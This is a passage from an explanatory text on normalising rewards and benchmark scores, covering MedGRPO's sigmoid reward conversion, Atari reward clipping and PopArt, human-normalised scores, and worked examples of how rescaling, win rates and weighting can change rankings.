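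Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *MedGRPO*, use a curve instead of a divisor. They trained models to describe medical videos and to locate instruments in them, using datasets of very different difficulty. The typical overlap between the model's box around an instrument and the correct one was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. For each dataset and task, they took the median score of the model before reinforcement learning and its interquartile range (IQR), which spans the middle half of the scores. They then converted a score x into

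reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(x − median) / IQR))

A median score maps to 0.5 on every dataset. If the scores are symmetric, the lower quartile maps to 0.18 and the upper quartile to 0.82. Very high scores all map to values near 1, so a single outlier can't dominate.

When Su and colleagues left the conversion out, training collapsed. Accuracy on one surgical safety task fell from 0.894 to 0.020, and overlap in locating instruments fell from 0.177 to 0.010. With the conversion, the two scores were 0.896 and 0.202. They attribute the collapse to the higher raw rewards of the easy datasets, which they think pulled the updates towards those datasets.

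That explanation doesn't fit the method they describe. After the conversion, they apply ordinary GRPO, which subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Shifting a dataset's median or multiplying its scale by a constant would therefore cancel out. The conversion can affect training only through the curve's nonlinearity and through rewards that have several parts, such as the captions' two averaged scores or the penalty for unreadable output. The ablation is good evidence that something in the conversion mattered for this model, but weak evidence that equal medians did.

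GoLongRL replaces GRPO's divisor with one that adjusts to the spread of rewards as the model changes. MedGRPO's constants are set using the starting model and then stay fixed. For rewards that go straight into GRPO, GoLongRL's approach seems the better way to correct for differences in scale. A fixed curve is more useful before adding different measures together, or when a few extreme scores would otherwise determine the scale.

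### How Atari agents dealt with reward size

Reinforcement learning had this problem well before language models. In the Atari games that became a standard test in the 2010s, one game may give one point for an event while another gives thousands. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to use the same learning program and settings for every game, so they *clipped* the rewards, replacing every gain with 1 and every loss with −1.

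Clipping made the games' rewards comparable in size but changed the agent's objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200. After clipping, both are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to chase a ghost when a pellet is nearer. It learns to collect rewards often, which doesn't always lead to a high score.

Hado van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt in 2016 to avoid this. The agent contains a network that predicts future reward, and PopArt trains it on targets standardised by a running mean μ and standard deviation σ. Since μ and σ keep changing, each update would also distort everything the network had already learned. PopArt prevents that by adjusting the last layer at the same moment. If that layer has weights w and a constant b, and the new values are μ′ and σ′, then

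w′ = σw / σ′

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′

The predictions are unchanged when converted back to game points. A ghost is still worth at least 20 pellets, because the rescaling within a game is linear. In 2018, Matteo Hessel and colleagues trained one agent on 57 games, giving each game its own μ and σ. The agent beat the human reference score on the median game.

### Averages, reference points and win rates

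Evaluators who combine scores for a report have the same problem of spread, even though no training is involved. For example, Lv and colleagues compare their model, trained with plain GRPO, with an earlier model of the same size, QwenLong-L1.5, using scores that QwenLong-L1.5's developers had reported.

| Benchmark | QwenLong-L1.5 | GoLongRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocMath | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
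| LongBench-V2 | 47.9 | 45.5 | −2.4 |
| Frames | 67.4 | 66.6 | −0.8 |
| MRCR | 47.9 | 67.5 | +19.6 |
| CorpusQA | 64.7 | 65.1 | +0.4 |
| LongBench | 65.8 | 65.9 | +0.1 |
| Mean | 59.4 | 62.2 | +2.8 |

GoLongRL's lead comes entirely from MRCR, which tests retrieval from long texts. Without it, QwenLong-L1.5 would lead by 0.5 points. The developers had also added training data to address weak retrieval after seeing how earlier versions scored, so MRCR, which had the most influence on the mean, was not fully held out. GoLongRL may well be better at retrieval, but these scores don't support the claim that it is better on long documents overall.

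Rescaling each benchmark between two reference points is the usual remedy. The best-known example is the human-normalised Atari score:

100% × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Random play gets 0% and the human tester 100% on every game, so each percentage places the agent relative to those two, which raw game points don't do. The range of scores can still differ greatly between games. In results that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, random play scored 16,257 points on Video Pinball and the human tester 17,298. The agent scored 42,684, which is 2,539% on this scale, mainly because the human barely beat random play. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 0%. A few games like Video Pinball can dominate a mean over 49 games, so researchers often reported the median instead. But the median can miss large changes on individual games. An agent could go from 0% to 50% on its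 worst game without changing the median.

The choice of reference points can change which system ranks first. Suppose system A scores 90 and 30 on two benchmarks and system B scores 80 and 38, so A has the higher mean, 60 to 59. An audit then finds that half of the tasks in the second benchmark are impossible, so the evaluator treats 50 as the maximum score and rescales A's 30 to 60 and B's 38 to 76. B now has the higher mean, 78 to 75.

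| | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Mean | Second, rescaled | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 30 | **60** | 60 | 75 |
| System B | 80 | 38 | 59 | 76 | **78** |

Rescaling doubled B's lead on the second benchmark from 8 points to 16, which outweighs A's lead of 10 on the first, although neither system's work had changed. Any maximum score below 80 on the second benchmark would reverse the order. The correction reasonably describes how much of the possible work each system did, but it also doubles the second benchmark's weight, and nothing in the audit was a reason to think that the second kind of work had become twice as important.

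Ranks and win rates don't depend on the units of the scores. A system's *win rate* here is the share of comparisons it wins when compared with every other system on every task. It stays the same if a task's scores are transformed in a way that preserves their order, and an extreme score on one task can't dominate it. However, a lead of 0.1 points, which may be noise, counts as much as a lead of 40.

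Win rates also depend on which other systems are in the comparison. The next example compares A and B on five tasks, then adds a weaker system, C.

| System | Tasks 1–3 (each) | Tasks 4–5 (each) | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | **60%** | 60% |
| B | 70 | 70 | 40% | **70%** |
| C | 60 | 60 | – | 20% |

Model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so A ranks higher by number of wins. Adding model C, which loses to B on all five tasks but beats A on two, puts B ahead, with seven wins in its ten comparisons to A's six. A developer that entered several versions of a model like C could unintentionally change a leaderboard's ranking in this way.

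Comparing A and B only with each other, or against a fixed panel of opponents, prevents the reversal. With either method, the choice of tasks can still affect the result. The model-based capability scales discussed earlier use the size of the differences as well, but they too give some benchmarks more influence than others.

### Choosing the weights

Standardising each reward separately removes arbitrary differences in units, but it doesn't necessarily make one standard deviation of style as important as one standard deviation of correctness. In the first example, a correct answer adds 1/0.5 = 2 units and a point of style adds 1/3.04 = 0.33, so being correct counts as much as about 6 points of style. In another group with half the spread in style, it would count as much as about 3. The relative weight of correctness and style therefore changes from prompt to prompt, even though nobody chose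 to change it.

When the units are meaningful, it is better to set the exchange rate between them directly. A developer who thinks a correct answer is worth 4 points of style can multiply correctness by 4, which gives totals of 6, 12, 9 and 3. If no amount of style should make up for a wrong answer, a condition like the one in the GDPO experiments is more reliable than a large weight. Standardising is most useful when the units are arbitrary, as they are for raw reward-model outputs, but someone still has to choose the weights afterwards, even if the choice is to make them equal.

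An evaluator can at least show how much depends on that choice. If the second benchmark in the A and B example gets a share w of the weight, A leads as long as

10(1 − w) > 8w

which means w below 56%. Reporting "A leads unless the second benchmark gets more than 56% of the weight" is more informative than either average, and it takes one extra line. With many benchmarks no single threshold exists, but the evaluator can recompute the ranking under several defensible sets of weights and publish the separate scores, so that a buyer who cares mainly about one kind of work can apply different ones.
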